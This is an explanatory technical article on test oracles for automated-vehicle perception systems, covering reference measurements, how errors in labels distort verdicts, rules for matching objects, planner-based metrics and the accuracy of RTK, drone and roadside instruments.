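# Test oracles for perception systems: choosing a reference, using a simulator, and accounting for the oracle's own error

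## What a test oracle is and why perception systems lack a ready one

A perception system turns sensor data into statements about its surroundings. In an automated vehicle, the data come from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), and the output is usually a list of objects, each with a type, a position and a speed. To check a statement such as "pedestrian, 40 metres ahead", testers need a second source of information about the same moment and a rule for comparing the two. The source and the rule together are called the test oracle. The component being tested is the system under test. The oracle gives each test case a verdict of pass, fail, or inconclusive if the evidence supports neither.

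For much ordinary software, the oracle is easy to obtain. Anyone testing a routine that squares numbers can enter 7 and check that the result is 49. For a photograph of a street, however, the expected result has to come from a person, a measuring instrument, another sensor or a simulator, all of which are sometimes wrong. When the system's report of a pedestrian differs from the expected result, the disagreement alone does not show which is wrong.

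### The oracle problem in software testing

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "test oracle" to work William Howden published in 1978. In a fuller 1981 definition, which the software tester Michael Bolton quotes in a post on DevelopSense, Howden wrote that testing requires an "external mechanism" for checking output. This mechanism may consist of tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results or informal descriptions of what the program should do. The oracle problem is the difficulty of finding a mechanism that can tell correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour for a given input.

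Early writers on testing tended to assume that the expected result was readily available. Cem Kaner recounts in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* how Elaine Weyuker challenged this assumption in *On Testing Nontestable Programs* (1980), arguing that a usable oracle seldom exists. Her "non-testable" programs are those that people write to find an answer they don't already have. She observed that testers often have a partial oracle instead, which lets them reject some outputs without knowing the right one. Bolton's example is a cosine of 4.2, which must be wrong because cosines lie between −1 and 1. A pedestrian four metres tall is suspect for a similar reason. Such checks take little effort and are worth running, but they cannot confirm that a plausible output of 40 m is correct or estimate how often a system errs.

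Davis and Weyuker proposed using a pseudo-oracle when the correct answer is unknown. This is a second program for the same task, written independently by a different team, perhaps in a different programming language. Testers run both programs on the same input and accept the result if the outputs agree. If one program returns 12.7 and the other 12.9, at least one has a fault, and testers must find out which. Agreement raises confidence in the result only to the extent that the two teams did not make the same mistake. Barr and colleagues describe an extension to many versions, in which the oracle accepts an answer if some minimum number of programs agree on it.

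In their survey, Barr and colleagues also sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by where the oracle came from. In 317 of them, the oracle was a specification of what the program should do. Another 245 derived it from other sources, such as documentation, an earlier version of the program or a pseudo-oracle. A further 76 relied on faults that are obvious in nearly any program, such as crashes. The remaining 56 dealt with the lack of an automatic oracle, which leaves a person to judge the outputs.

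### Why perception is a hard case

Little of this fully carries over to a pedestrian detector. A specification such as "Report every pedestrian" is easy to write, but the software receives a camera image as an array of brightness values, and nobody can state in terms of those values which arrays contain a pedestrian. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) reports the view in the safety literature that no one can fully specify a perception system, except by pointing to its training data. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for vehicle electronics, assumes that a full specification exists.

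Checking for obvious faults such as crashes doesn't help much either, because a detector that misses a pedestrian still returns a well-formed list, with one entry too few. Comparing the detector's output with an earlier version's can show what has changed, but if the old version missed a pedestrian that the new one detects, the comparison flags the improvement as a discrepancy.

Metamorphic testing goes further by checking a relation that must hold between several runs of the same program. Barr and colleagues give the example of the exponential function, where multiplying $e^{0.3}$ by $e^{-0.3}$ must give 1, whatever the right value of $e^{0.3}$ is. For a detector, a tester might mirror an image left to right and require the pedestrian to appear at the mirrored position. A clear violation exposes a fault without the tester needing to know anything about the scene. But a detector that places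 every pedestrian one metre too far away in both images still satisfies the relation.

So a perception system looks much like one of Weyuker's non-testable programs, with one large difference. When a program computes a quantity that nobody has computed before, the answer exists nowhere outside the computation, but a pedestrian in the road has a position that someone could in principle have measured. The oracle problem for perception is therefore largely a measurement problem, in which testers need to establish how close a measurement is to the true value and how they can know that.

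In the usual arrangement, as Hoss and colleagues describe it, a reference perception system and the system under test observe the same real scene at the same time, and a metric compares their results. This has the form of a pseudo-oracle, with two complications. First, two sensors never return identical numbers, so testers must check for agreement within a tolerance, after deciding which reported objects correspond to each other (matching). Second, the reference deserves more trust than the system under test only if someone has shown that it is more accurate and does not fail in the same situations.

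Each possible source of the expected result brings its own errors. A person drawing boxes on images may overlook a half-hidden child. A satellite-positioning receiver in a pedestrian's rucksack records its own position, which differs slightly from that of the pedestrian's body. A second lidar can miss a dark coat in the rain just as the first one does. A simulator holds the pedestrian's exact coordinates because its software placed the pedestrian there, but its sensor data may differ from what real sensors would record. *MoDitector* (2025), which describes a method for finding failures in individual modules of a driving system, names obtaining ground truth without human annotation as the main challenge and reads object positions from the simulator. Hoss and colleagues regard real-world tests as pivotal because sensor hardware interacts with the real environment in ways that are hard to replicate.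 *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey of research on the gap between simulated and real tests, counts 40 studies that evaluate camera perception, 17 for lidar and only 7 for radar.

Supervised machine learning still has an oracle problem, though labelled examples can hide it by giving developers a stock of expected results before they have a system. Liem and Panichella (2020), in *Oracle Issues in Machine Learning and Where to Find Them*, acknowledge that one could argue the labels remove the problem, and show why they do not. They ran four well-known classifiers on the 50,000 validation images of the standard ImageNet benchmark, in which a classifier must assign each photograph to one of 1,000 categories. Each classifier had the official label among its five best guesses more than 90% of the time, but for 2,269 images (4.5%), none of the four did.

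That figure is not a count of wrong labels, because some of those images may just be difficult. All four classifiers also learned from the same training set, so their shared disagreement with a label is weaker evidence of an error than it would be if they were independent. But there is reason to suspect some of the labels. Every image has a single label, although many show several objects, and the list of categories contains pairs that Liem and Panichella class as synonyms, such as "laptop" and "notebook". A classifier whose first guess is "notebook" for an image labelled "laptop" is marked wrong, even though most people would accept that answer.

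### Ground truth, reference, error and uncertainty

In an invented example, a small driverless shuttle carries passengers around a campus, and its pedestrian detector has to meet two requirements. When a pedestrian stands 40 m ahead, the detector must report a position within 0.5 m of the true position. It must also miss fewer than 1 in 100 pedestrians. A single test case can show whether the detector meets the first requirement for one pedestrian at one moment. Testing the second takes many cases because it sets a rate.

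Ground truth is the actual state of the world. In one test of the invented shuttle, it is the pedestrian's exact distance of 40.00 m. The reference is the data that testers use in place of ground truth, such as a reading of 40.06 m from a surveyor's laser instrument. Barr and colleagues define ground truth as an oracle that always gives the right answer, and add that no one can know it outside the most trivial cases. The term is often used more loosely: publishers of datasets apply it to their labels, and *MoDitector* applies it to positions from a simulator. A reader who sees it in a test report should therefore ask what instrument, person or program produced the numbers.

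Error is the difference between a value and the true value. If the true distance is 40.00 m and the laser instrument reads 40.06 m, the error is +0.06 m. In a real test, testers don't know the true distance, so they can't calculate the error exactly. They can state the uncertainty, which Hoss and colleagues define as "doubt about the validity of the result of a measurement", or a figure that expresses the doubt. Suppose the instrument has a standard uncertainty of 0.05 m, meaning that the doubt about a reading corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.05 m. Doubling it gives an expanded uncertainty of 0.10 m and an interval from 39.96 m to 40.16 m. If the errors are roughly normally distributed, intervals built this way contain the true distance about 95% of the time.

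Errors also differ in whether averaging repeated readings reduces them. Suppose the instrument sits 0.10 m behind the point on the shuttle from which the detector measures, and nobody has allowed for the offset. Every reading is then 0.10 m too long, and so is the average of a hundred readings. This kind of error is called bias. Averaging does reduce random error. If independent readings scatter around the right value with a standard deviation of 0.10 m, the average of $n$ readings has a standard deviation of $0.10/\sqrt{n}$ m, which is 0.01 m for a hundred readings. Because this bias shifts every reading by the same amount, a biased reference can look excellent to anyone who judges it by how well its readings agree with each other.

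### Hits, ghosts and misses

A perception system can get more than an object's position wrong. Hoss and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about an object's state (the system underestimates a road user's speed), about its existence (the system does not detect the road user at all) and about its class (the system reports a pedestrian as a cyclist). The shuttle's 0.5 m limit concerns state, and its limit of 1 in 100 concerns existence.

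For existence, testers count three outcomes. A true positive is a real object that the system reports. A false positive is a reported object that was not there, which Hoss and colleagues also call a ghost object. A false negative, or miss, is a real object that the system fails to report. The miss rate is

$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{false negatives}}{\text{true positives} + \text{false negatives}}$$

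where the denominator is the number of real objects. There is usually no sensible count of true negatives, because nobody can list all the places where no pedestrian stood. Testers more often state false positives per image or per hour of driving.

These definitions refer to what was really there, but in practice testers compare the detector's output with a reference, so errors in the reference cause errors in the counts. If the reference omits a real pedestrian (a missing label) and the detector finds her, testers count a ghost. They count a miss if the reference contains a pedestrian who was never there (a phantom label) and the detector correctly reports nothing.

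### How a bad oracle misleads

Kaner describes two mistakes that a tester can make by relying on an oracle. In "the miss", the tester believes that a program passed although it did something wrong. In "the false alarm", the tester believes that it failed although it behaved properly. Kaner illustrates both with cases from the testing writer Doug Hoffman. A program that adds 2 and 2 and returns 4 passes a simple check, even if it took ten hours. A test that requires a page to print within a minute fails if another computer has just sent the printer a long document, although the program may have done everything right. "Miss" already has a meaning for detectors, so "false pass" and "false fail" are safer names here.

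Barr and colleagues use logic to express the same two mistakes. Write $D(a)$ for "the oracle accepts behaviour $a$" and $G(a)$ for "behaviour $a$ is right". An oracle is sound if $D(a) \Rightarrow G(a)$, so that it never gives a false pass, and complete if $G(a) \Rightarrow D(a)$, so that it never gives a false fail. They note that an oracle cannot generally be both. Their definition allows an oracle to return no answer for some tests, so a verdict can be inconclusive. Automated-driving research often omits this verdict. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), for example, the oracle returns "pass" or "fail" for each property under test.

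In the invented shuttle example, the same flaw in the reference can produce both mistakes. Suppose the pedestrian stands at 40.0 m and the reference has a bias of +0.3 m, so it reads 40.3 m. A detector that reports 40.6 m is off by 0.6 m and should fail, but the test measures an error of 0.3 m and passes it. A detector that reports 39.7 m is off by only 0.3 m and should pass, but the test measures an error of 0.6 m and fails it.

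Random error in the reference causes wrong verdicts mainly when the detector's true error is near the limit. For example, a detector with a steady true error of 0.45 m should pass a test with a 0.5 m limit. But if the reference is unbiased and its readings scatter normally with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the measured difference exceeds 0.5 m in about 31% of repeated tests, and each of those is a false fail.

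The miss rate is even more sensitive to labelling errors, because the limit is so low. Suppose 1,000 pedestrians cross in front of the shuttle and the detector misses 15 of them, a rate of 1.5% that should fail. If the people who labelled the recordings overlooked 8 of those 15, the reference holds 992 pedestrians, of whom the detector missed 7. The measured rate is 0.7%, and the detector passes. Now suppose a better detector misses only 6 of the 1,000, and the labellers found every pedestrian but also labelled 10 that weren't there. The detector correctly reports nothing at those 10 places, so the test counts 16 misses among 1,010 entries, or 1.6%, and the better detector fails. In both cases the labellers were wrong about no more than 1% of the entries, which would count as careful labelling in most other work.

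The false pass is the more dangerous mistake, since it puts a faulty shuttle on the road. A false fail wastes engineering time, and it can also make the detector more dangerous if engineers adjust it to match the reference. With the biased reference above, a detector that placed the pedestrian 0.3 m too near would end up placing her 0.3 m too far away, which is more dangerous for a vehicle that has to brake. Supervised learning can introduce the same bias without anyone intending it. Liem and Panichella point out that training and test data usually come from the same dataset, and that a perfectly trained system would match that dataset perfectly. If the labels consistently place pedestrians 0.3 m too far away, a detector trained on them will tend to do the same, and a test against labels from the same source will record no error.

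## Defining the verdict before collecting data

Even with an error-free reference, testers have to decide which objects belong in the test, how close two positions must be to count as the same object, and when to compare the detector's list of objects with the reference list. Hoss (2023), in *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections*, goes through these decisions one by one because he found no comprehensive treatment of them in the literature. His counts of hits, ghosts and misses depend on which reported objects match which reference objects, so changing the matching rules can alter every count even if the detector and the reference stay the same.

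Testers have two reasons to write the rules down before they record anything. First, some rules determine what the equipment has to store. To count computing time against a detector, for instance, testers need to record when each object list became available, because they can't recover that from the camera images afterwards. Second, a team that has already seen a miss rate of 1.2% may be tempted to choose exclusions that bring it below 1%.

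### Which objects count

The verdict can depend on whether the test covers the perception software alone or the sensors as well. Suppose a pedestrian stands beyond the range of a vehicle's lidar. A test of the software alone should not count a miss, because the software received no data about her, but a test that includes the sensors should, because it is partly meant to reveal their limited range. Hoss links this choice to the reference hardware. If people label the vehicle's own recordings, the reference and the system use the same sensor data, so any difference comes from the processing. To find the sensors' limits, for example in heavy rain, testers need separate, better sensors.

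A mismatch between a test's purpose and its reference distorts the miss rate. Labels drawn on the vehicle's own recordings omit any pedestrian that none of its sensors registered, which makes the result too favourable when the test covers the whole system. The nuScenes dataset, a public collection of labelled drives through Boston and Singapore, includes an object in its reference only if at least one lidar or radar point fell on it. Its tracking benchmark also accepts systems that use only cameras, and as Hoss notes, it tests them even where the lidar could detect objects further away than the cameras could. Some of their misses are therefore due to the cameras' limits, and counting these is fair when comparing sensor types but not when comparing camera software.

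Even when the purpose is clear, testers need to account for differences between the fields of view of the reference and the sensor under test. In an earlier test, Hoss used a hovering drone as the reference for a lidar beside a junction. The drone covered a rectangle of about 85 m by 45 m, and the lidar covered a wedge 145° wide and about 80 m long. In the area that only the lidar covered, every correct detection would look like a false positive. Testers can restrict the comparison to the overlap, as Hoss did, or classify those detections as inconclusive.

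A drone also records road users that are hidden from the vehicle. When a truck stands between the vehicle and a cyclist, testers could reasonably expect a detection if the system detected the cyclist a second earlier and should still be tracking him, or if its radar beams pass under the truck. They might not expect one if the planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed, already allows for someone being behind the truck. If testers count every undetected hidden road user as a miss, the miss rate depends heavily on how many trucks were nearby. If they exclude all hidden road users, a detector that loses track of a pedestrian as soon as she passes behind a parked van gets no penalty. Testers also have to define how much of a person must be out of sight for her to count as hidden.

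The labelling policy defines what counts as a pedestrian, which objects labellers should leave out and which parts of an object belong inside its box. If labellers class a person pushing a bicycle as a cyclist and the detector reports a pedestrian, a rule that requires equal classes records both a ghost and a miss, even though the detector located the person correctly. Hoss mentions the alternative of counting this as a hit with the wrong class. The nuScenes instructions are detailed but leave some box properties to annotators' "best judgment", so labellers can differ even under a careful policy.

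Testers usually exclude some areas too, to focus on objects that matter for driving. The nuScenes tracking evaluation ignores objects beyond 40 to 50 m, depending on their class, as well as bicycles in racks. Hoss warns that an excluded pedestrian far from the road may be running towards it. The edge of the tested area can also cause spurious misses. In the invented shuttle example, suppose testers ignore everything beyond 40 m. The reference places a pedestrian at 39.9 m and the detector reports her at 40.1 m, well within the 0.5 m tolerance. If testers apply the cut to each list separately, they keep the label but delete the detection, and the pedestrian counts as missed. Hoss suggests letting an object just outside the area match one just inside. Moving the edge to 45 m would also make sense for a requirement that applies at 40 m.

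### When two objects match

Before comparing positions, testers have to express both lists in the same coordinates. A small error in a sensor's angle causes a sideways error that grows with distance (half a degree is about 0.35 m at 40 m) and can push a correct detection beyond the matching threshold. The checklist therefore has an entry for the size and cause of this error.

Testers then need a distance function. One common choice is the distance between the centres of the two boxes on the ground. Another is intersection over union, the area or volume the boxes share divided by the total they cover. It equals 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. Unlike centre distance, it accounts for size and orientation, but the same position error lowers it more for small objects. Suppose a pedestrian's box measures 0.6 m by 0.6 m on the ground, and the invented shuttle's detector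 reports a box of the right size 0.3 m too far away. The boxes share 0.18 m² and together cover 0.54 m², an overlap of 0.33. A rule that requires an overlap of 0.5 counts this as a ghost and a miss, although the position error is well within the shuttle's limit. The rule accepts errors of only up to 0.2 m for this box, so it is unintentionally stricter than the requirement.

Matching thresholds vary between tests. nuScenes tracking uses a centre distance of 2 m, and Hoss's drone test used 1.5 m. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) used 1 m for its centre-distance score and an overlap of 70% for average precision, the standard detection score. A loose threshold can count two unrelated errors as a hit. If the detector overlooks a pedestrian and reports a ghost 1.7 m from her, a 2 m rule counts one correct detection. A tight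 threshold turns position errors into existence errors. With a threshold of 0.5 m, a pedestrian reported 0.6 m out of place adds to the shuttle's miss rate, even though the detector found her. The matching threshold should therefore be wider than the limit for position error, and testers should check the position accuracy of matched pairs separately.

Where people stand close together, the result also depends on how the test pairs the detector's reports with pedestrians. Suppose two pedestrians stand at 0 m and 1.5 m along a kerb, and the detector reports people at 0.9 m and 3.0 m. A procedure that takes the closest pair first matches the report at 0.9 m to the pedestrian at 1.5 m. The remaining report and pedestrian are 3.0 m apart, which exceeds a 2 m threshold, so the test counts one hit, one ghost and one miss. The Hungarian algorithm, which minimises the total distance over all pairs,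 matches the report at 0.9 m to the pedestrian at 0 m and the report at 3.0 m to the pedestrian at 1.5 m, so the test counts two hits.

Most procedures match reported objects to reference objects one to one, so if the detector reports one pedestrian twice, the extra report counts as a ghost detection. Testers can allow several reports to match one person if duplicates don't harm the planner. Allowing one report to match several people is riskier, because a single box over a group of three would then count as detecting all of them, even if two walk off in another direction.

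### One scene under two rule sets

Hoss illustrates the effect of these choices with an example in which the system detects only the rear end of a truck. The dimensions below are invented, as are the pedestrian and cyclist added to the scene. The truck is 10 m long and 2.5 m wide, and the detector's box covers only the last 3 m. The box's centre is 3.5 m from the truck's and the overlap is 0.30, so the detection does not match the truck under either a 2 m centre-distance rule or a 0.5 overlap rule. The detector also reports the pedestrian twice, with both boxes within 0.3 m of her, and the cyclist is riding out of sight in front of the truck.

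Rule set A requires the reported and reference centres to be within 2 m of each other, requires one-to-one matching, and counts hidden road users. Rule set B requires the edges nearest to the vehicle to be within 0.5 m of each other, allows several reports per object, and excludes hidden road users.

| Object | Rule set A | Rule set B |
|---|---|---|
| Truck, rear end detected | 1 ghost, 1 miss | 1 hit |
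| Pedestrian, reported twice | 1 hit, 1 ghost | 1 hit |
| Cyclist in front of the truck | 1 miss | not counted |
| Total | 1 hit, 2 ghosts, 2 misses | 2 hits |
| Miss rate | 2 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

Rule set B gives the more sensible verdict on the truck if the vehicle is following it, because the distance to the truck's rear end determines when to brake. If the vehicle is going to overtake, the truck's length matters, and a box that is 7 m too short is a serious error. Centre distance can also be too lenient. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) replaces it with the distance between corners, on the grounds that planning depends on clearance and that the centre rule does not penalise small diagonal displacements.

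### Time and confidence

Two sensors rarely record at the same moments, so testers usually interpolate one set of positions to the other's timestamps. They must also decide which moment a reported object describes. They can date each object list to the moment the sensor took its data, which measures detection quality and ignores computing time, or to the list's arrival at the planner, which measures what the vehicle can use. Suppose the invented shuttle drives at 5 m/s and its detector needs 0.2 s. A perfect detection of a standing pedestrian at 40 m arrives when she is 39 m away, so it passes the 0.5 m limit under the first convention and fails under the second.

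"Miss fewer than 1 in 100 pedestrians" is ambiguous when each pedestrian appears in many frames. If a pedestrian is in view for 50 frames and the detector misses her in only the first 5, the miss rate is 10% counted by frame and zero counted by pedestrian. The nuScenes tracking evaluation counts every missed frame as a false negative and also reports the longest gap, which distinguishes scattered single misses from a long run of consecutive misses. Hoss allows for a rule that ignores a single missed frame, provided someone can show that the miss is irrelevant to driving.

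Similar decisions arise at the start and end of a track, the record of one object over time. Many systems report a new object only after several consistent detections. Schreier and colleagues, for instance, required four consecutive frames before passing an object to the planner. Counting those first frames as misses penalises a necessary delay, but ignoring them hides a detector that reacts slowly when a child steps out from between parked cars. Reporting the delay separately is more informative, and nuScenes does this in addition to counting the misses.

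Testers can match single frames, whole tracks or parts of tracks. In Hoss's drone test, two tracks matched if their average centre distance was below 1.5 m. Averaging tolerates brief disturbances but can hide a dangerous one. For example, a track that is 0.5 m off for nine seconds and 8 m off for one second averages 1.25 m and counts as a match.

Detectors also attach a confidence to each object, and testers have to choose a threshold above which a report counts. A lower threshold produces more ghosts but fewer misses. For its leaderboard, nuScenes averages tracking scores over 40 thresholds, which avoids favouring systems tuned to one value. The shuttle will drive with a single threshold, so its test should use that threshold instead of an average.

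When a system reports a position as a probability distribution, testers can measure distance in units of the stated uncertainty (the Mahalanobis distance). This allows for genuine uncertainty but makes reports with a large stated uncertainty easy to match. An error of 3 m is six standard deviations for a detector that reports a standard deviation of 0.5 m, but only one for a detector that reports 3 m. A fixed upper limit in metres prevents the second detector from gaining an advantage this way.

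When Hoss applied the checklist to his own drone test, he marked five entries as containing details he had never published. One of these details was that the test used no confidence threshold.

### Verdicts based on consequences

All of these rules compare a detection with a reference entry, but a close match is not always safe. Hoss points out that a matched object can be dangerous if the system misjudges its speed, while missing an object that is far enough away can be harmless. Another option is to give the system's object list and the reference list to the same planner and compare the plans it produces.

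Planning KL-divergence, or PKL, works this way. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a neural network on recorded drives to predict where a car will go, given a map and the objects around it. For each of a series of moments over the next four seconds or so, the network assigns a probability to every 0.3 m square near the car. PKL adds up, over those moments, the Kullback–Leibler divergence

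$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

where $P_i$ is the probability of square $i$ given the reference list and $Q_i$ is its probability given the system's list. The result is zero if the two lists lead to the same predictions. In an invented case with only two possible outcomes, suppose the reference list gives a 90% chance of driving on and a 10% chance of stopping. A ghost directly ahead reverses those figures, and the divergence is 1.76. A ghost on the pavement shifts them to 88% and 12%, for a divergence of about 0.002. A plain count would treat both ghosts alike.

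Philion and colleagues showed people pairs of faulty object lists for the same scene, using pairs that PKL and the nuScenes detection score ranked in opposite orders of danger. People's choices matched PKL's ranking in 79% of 730 responses. This is moderate support for PKL, because the responses were lay opinions about artificial errors and some participants' comments suggested that they had misunderstood the task. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (Guo, Caesar and colleagues, 2020) scored every submission to the nuScenes detection challenge with PKL and found that the results were only somewhat correlated with mean average precision, so the choice of verdict can change which detector looks best.

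Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) replaces the trained planner with explicit rules. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) defines a situation as dangerous when the distance to another road user is less than a calculated safe distance. As Hoss and colleagues explain, a safety-critical ghost occurs when the situation is dangerous according to the system's list but not according to the reference. A safety-critical miss is the reverse. For a pedestrian standing on a residential road, the 2017 paper's example requires the vehicle to be able to stop at least 0.5 m away from her. Suppose the invented shuttle drives at 5 m/s, might accelerate at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 s, and then brakes at 4 m/s². It needs

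$$5 \times 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 0.5^2 + \frac{6^2}{2 \times 4} = 7.25 \text{ m}$$

to stop, so the safe distance is 7.75 m. If a pedestrian stands at 7.6 m and the detector reports 7.9 m, the result is a safety-critical miss, even though the detector found her and was only 0.3 m out. But if the detector overlooks her completely at 40 m, RSS records nothing at that moment.

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) endorses that outcome, arguing that a sensing failure should not count as a failure if the vehicle can still comply with the safety model. For the shuttle, this would mean dropping the 40 m requirement, although early detection also lets a vehicle slow down gently. Hoss and colleagues wrote in their 2021 review that they knew of no work that extended these ghosts and misses to several time steps or demonstrated them on real data.

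Hoss and colleagues also describe incurred severity, a measure by Salay and colleagues that grades the harm. It is the worst-case severity of the action based on the system's list minus that of the action based on the reference list. If a planner leaves less room for cyclists than for pedestrians, mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist gives a positive value. The original case study covered only classification errors.

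These methods handle the half-detected truck well: a planner that only needs the distance to its rear end would behave almost identically with either list, and nobody has to choose a matching threshold. They still need a reference, however. If the labellers overlooked a pedestrian whom the detector found, the planner brakes when given the detector's list and drives on when given the reference list, so the detector is penalized for a correct detection. Faults in the planner also affect the verdict. If the planner ignores people at the kerb, the detector gets no penalty for missing them. *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective* (2021) objects that PKL may change drastically with a different planner and that its size is hard to interpret.

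In the best direct comparison of the two kinds of verdict, the simpler kind predicted collisions better. Schreier and colleagues tested 16 lidar detectors in driving runs in the CARLA simulator and checked which scores predicted the number of collisions. The nuScenes detection score, which matches objects by centre distance, had a correlation of 0.91 with collisions, and average precision with an overlap rule had 0.90. Two scores based on how far the planner's path shifted had correlations of 0.77 and 0.65, even though they used the same planning architecture that drove the car. Weighting average precision towards nearby objects raised its correlation to 0.955. The 16 detectors were eight designs at two stages of training, all tested with one planner, and PKL was not among the scores. Despite these limits, the result is a reason for testers to keep the ordinary counts and add a consequence-based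 score to them.

Recent work also estimates consequences without a full planner. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) scores a ghost by the speed the vehicle would lose and a miss by how hard it would have to brake. One ghost in nuScenes lasted 19 seconds at about 20 m ahead, which a frame-by-frame count would record as 39 false positives. The method first matches the tracker's output to the labels, so its scores still depend on the matching rule.

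## Measuring the scene with reference instruments

Once testers have set the rules for a verdict, they need a list of what was really in front of the vehicle. People can label the vehicle's own recordings, but checking a limit of 0.5 m at a distance of 40 m requires reference instruments.

### What each instrument covers

To measure positions accurately, testers usually put a satellite receiver on every road user in the test. Ordinary satellite positioning (GNSS, of which GPS is one system) can be wrong by several metres. Real-time kinematic (RTK) positioning reduces the error to centimetres by using a base station, a second receiver at a precisely known location nearby. Most errors affect both receivers in nearly the same way, so the base station can send a correction that removes them. An inertial measurement unit, which records accelerations and turning rates, is used to estimate position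 during short gaps in satellite reception and helps determine which way a vehicle is pointing. To locate a pedestrian relative to the test vehicle, testers subtract the vehicle's position from the pedestrian's and rotate the result into the vehicle's coordinates.

Other instruments observe the scene from the vehicle, the roadside or the air.

| Instrument | What it covers | Where it fails | Test it suits |
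|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite receiver and inertial unit on each road user | Every equipped road user, even when hidden from the vehicle | Near buildings, under trees and in tunnels; no data on anyone without a unit | Position accuracy with a few known road users on an open track |
| Extra sensors on the test vehicle | Everyone in the sensors' view, on any road | Same blind spots as the vehicle; often no better than an automated vehicle's own sensors | Comparing cheaper sensors with a better one |
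| Roadside sensors | Everyone within a fixed area | Beyond that area, and behind large vehicles | Many passes through one junction |
| Drone camera | Everyone visible from above, including people hidden from the vehicle | Under trees and bridges; in strong wind; short flights | Dense traffic and hidden road users at one place |
| Helicopter camera | The same view, following a vehicle along its route | Under trees and bridges; high cost | Longer drives in ordinary traffic |

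Receivers give positions only for people who carry them. If the detector correctly reports a passer-by without a receiver, the test counts a false positive, so testers need a closed site where they know everyone present. Every label in the reference then corresponds to a real person. Such a test is still weak evidence that the detector meets a limit such as 1 missed pedestrian in 100, because a thousand passes by the same three volunteers in the same coats do not represent a thousand different pedestrians.

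Sensors on the vehicle or at the roadside record people who carry no measuring equipment, but someone has to show how accurate those sensors are. *Highly accurate digital traffic recording as a basis for future mobility research* (2021) compares three ways to do this for mobile roadside stations. A car with RTK and an inertial unit records its own path to within 2 cm. Sensors on that car can also record the surrounding traffic, but less accurately, because errors in the car's measured movement add to the sensors' own errors. The third option is a drone hovering over the station, which takes little effort to operate.

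*Multi-Observer Vehicle Localization Case Study with Roadside Radar and Connected Vehicle Sensing* (2026) follows the first approach. A radar on a lamp post and a car with lidar tracked a second car, and the researchers used the second car's satellite and inertial unit only to evaluate the result. Keeping that unit out of the tracking is important because a reference that has contributed to a track will agree with it too closely.

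The accuracy of drone tracks varies from place to place. *Advanced computer vision for extracting georeferenced vehicle trajectories from drone imagery* (Fonod, Cho and colleagues, 2024) compared drone tracks with the RTK record of a car that drove through nine junctions in Songdo, South Korea. The average distance between the two tracks ranged from 0.24 m at the best junction to 1.88 m at the worst, and was below 1 m at seven of the nine. Even 0.24 m is about half of the invented shuttle's 0.5 m tolerance.

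It is not clear which instrument was wrong. When Fonod and colleagues made new aerial maps of the two worst junctions with more precisely surveyed markers, the average deviation fell from 1.88 m to 1.18 m at one and from 1.13 m to 0.82 m at the other. They call these reductions marginal and think satellite signals bouncing off tall buildings are a more plausible cause of the deviations. But a fall of more than a third at the worst junction suggests that the original map also contributed. The researchers call all these figures differences rather than errors because neither instrument counts as the truth.

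Their comparison also could not detect position errors along the car's path. The drones' clocks did not match the car's, so the researchers measured how far each satellite-measured position of the car lay from the nearest stretch of the drone track. If the drone had placed the car 2 m too far along the right path, the deviation would have been zero. The method did not cover pedestrians either.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Infrastructure-Based Radar System for Highway Traffic Monitoring* (2026) uses the same tracking software, Geo-trax, to extract 392,707 vehicle positions from drone footage as the reference for a roadside radar. According to the study, the reference's accuracy depends mainly on how well the software stabilizes the video, aligns it with an aerial map and converts image points to ground positions. Any error left from those steps is counted as radar error.

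### How satellite accuracy depends on the site

In *A Multi-Vehicle Dataset with Camera, LiDAR, and Radar Sensors*, Berthold, Forkel and Maehlisch (2026) fitted RTK and inertial units to a sensor vehicle and seven target vehicles. They drove the vehicles in close to ideal conditions, under open sky and less than 1 km from a base station. The manufacturer states that each unit is accurate to 1 cm in position and 0.03° in angle under perfect conditions, and a check before the recordings confirmed these figures. The position and orientation of one vehicle relative to another depend on two units, so the errors of both contribute to the error in the relative measurement.

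A unit measures its own position, so locating the vehicle's bumper also requires knowing where the unit sits relative to it. Berthold and colleagues scanned every vehicle in 3D and used features such as the unit's screws to align the scan with the unit's coordinates. They put the scans' accuracy at a few centimetres where the software had joined the surfaces correctly. With such good reception, the error in the receiver's position relative to the vehicle's outline can therefore exceed the error from the satellites.

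Formal test protocols set minimum requirements for reference measurements. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), which European laboratories use to rate new cars, requires positions accurate to 0.03 m, headings to 0.1° and speeds to 0.1 km/h. Laboratories must record at least 100 readings per second and use satellite time stamps to synchronise the target's data with the car's. The protocol's tests take place in dry weather, on tracks where the car does not pass under bridges or gantries.

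Reception is worse in most places where people drive. RTK also becomes less accurate with distance from the base station. *ForVis* (2026), a dataset of drone flights in forests, gives the horizontal accuracy of its receiver as 6 mm plus one millionth of that distance. The base station was about 18 km away, which gives a total of about 24 mm. Under the trees, the receiver got full-accuracy positions only intermittently, and the researchers did not accept them as ground truth.

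Buildings can also make the reference less accurate. *Odyssey* (2025), a dataset recorded partly in tunnels and parking garages, notes that even fairly small buildings or short underpasses can cause sporadic drops in accuracy. *Real-time Kinematic Ground Truth for the Oxford RobotCar Dataset* (2020) estimates that its reprocessed positions for drives through Oxford still have errors of typically less than 15 cm in latitude and longitude. In *Deep urban unaided precise Global Navigation Satellite System vehicle positioning* (2019), the reference unit's own accuracy estimate varied between 2 and 20 cm along a single city route.

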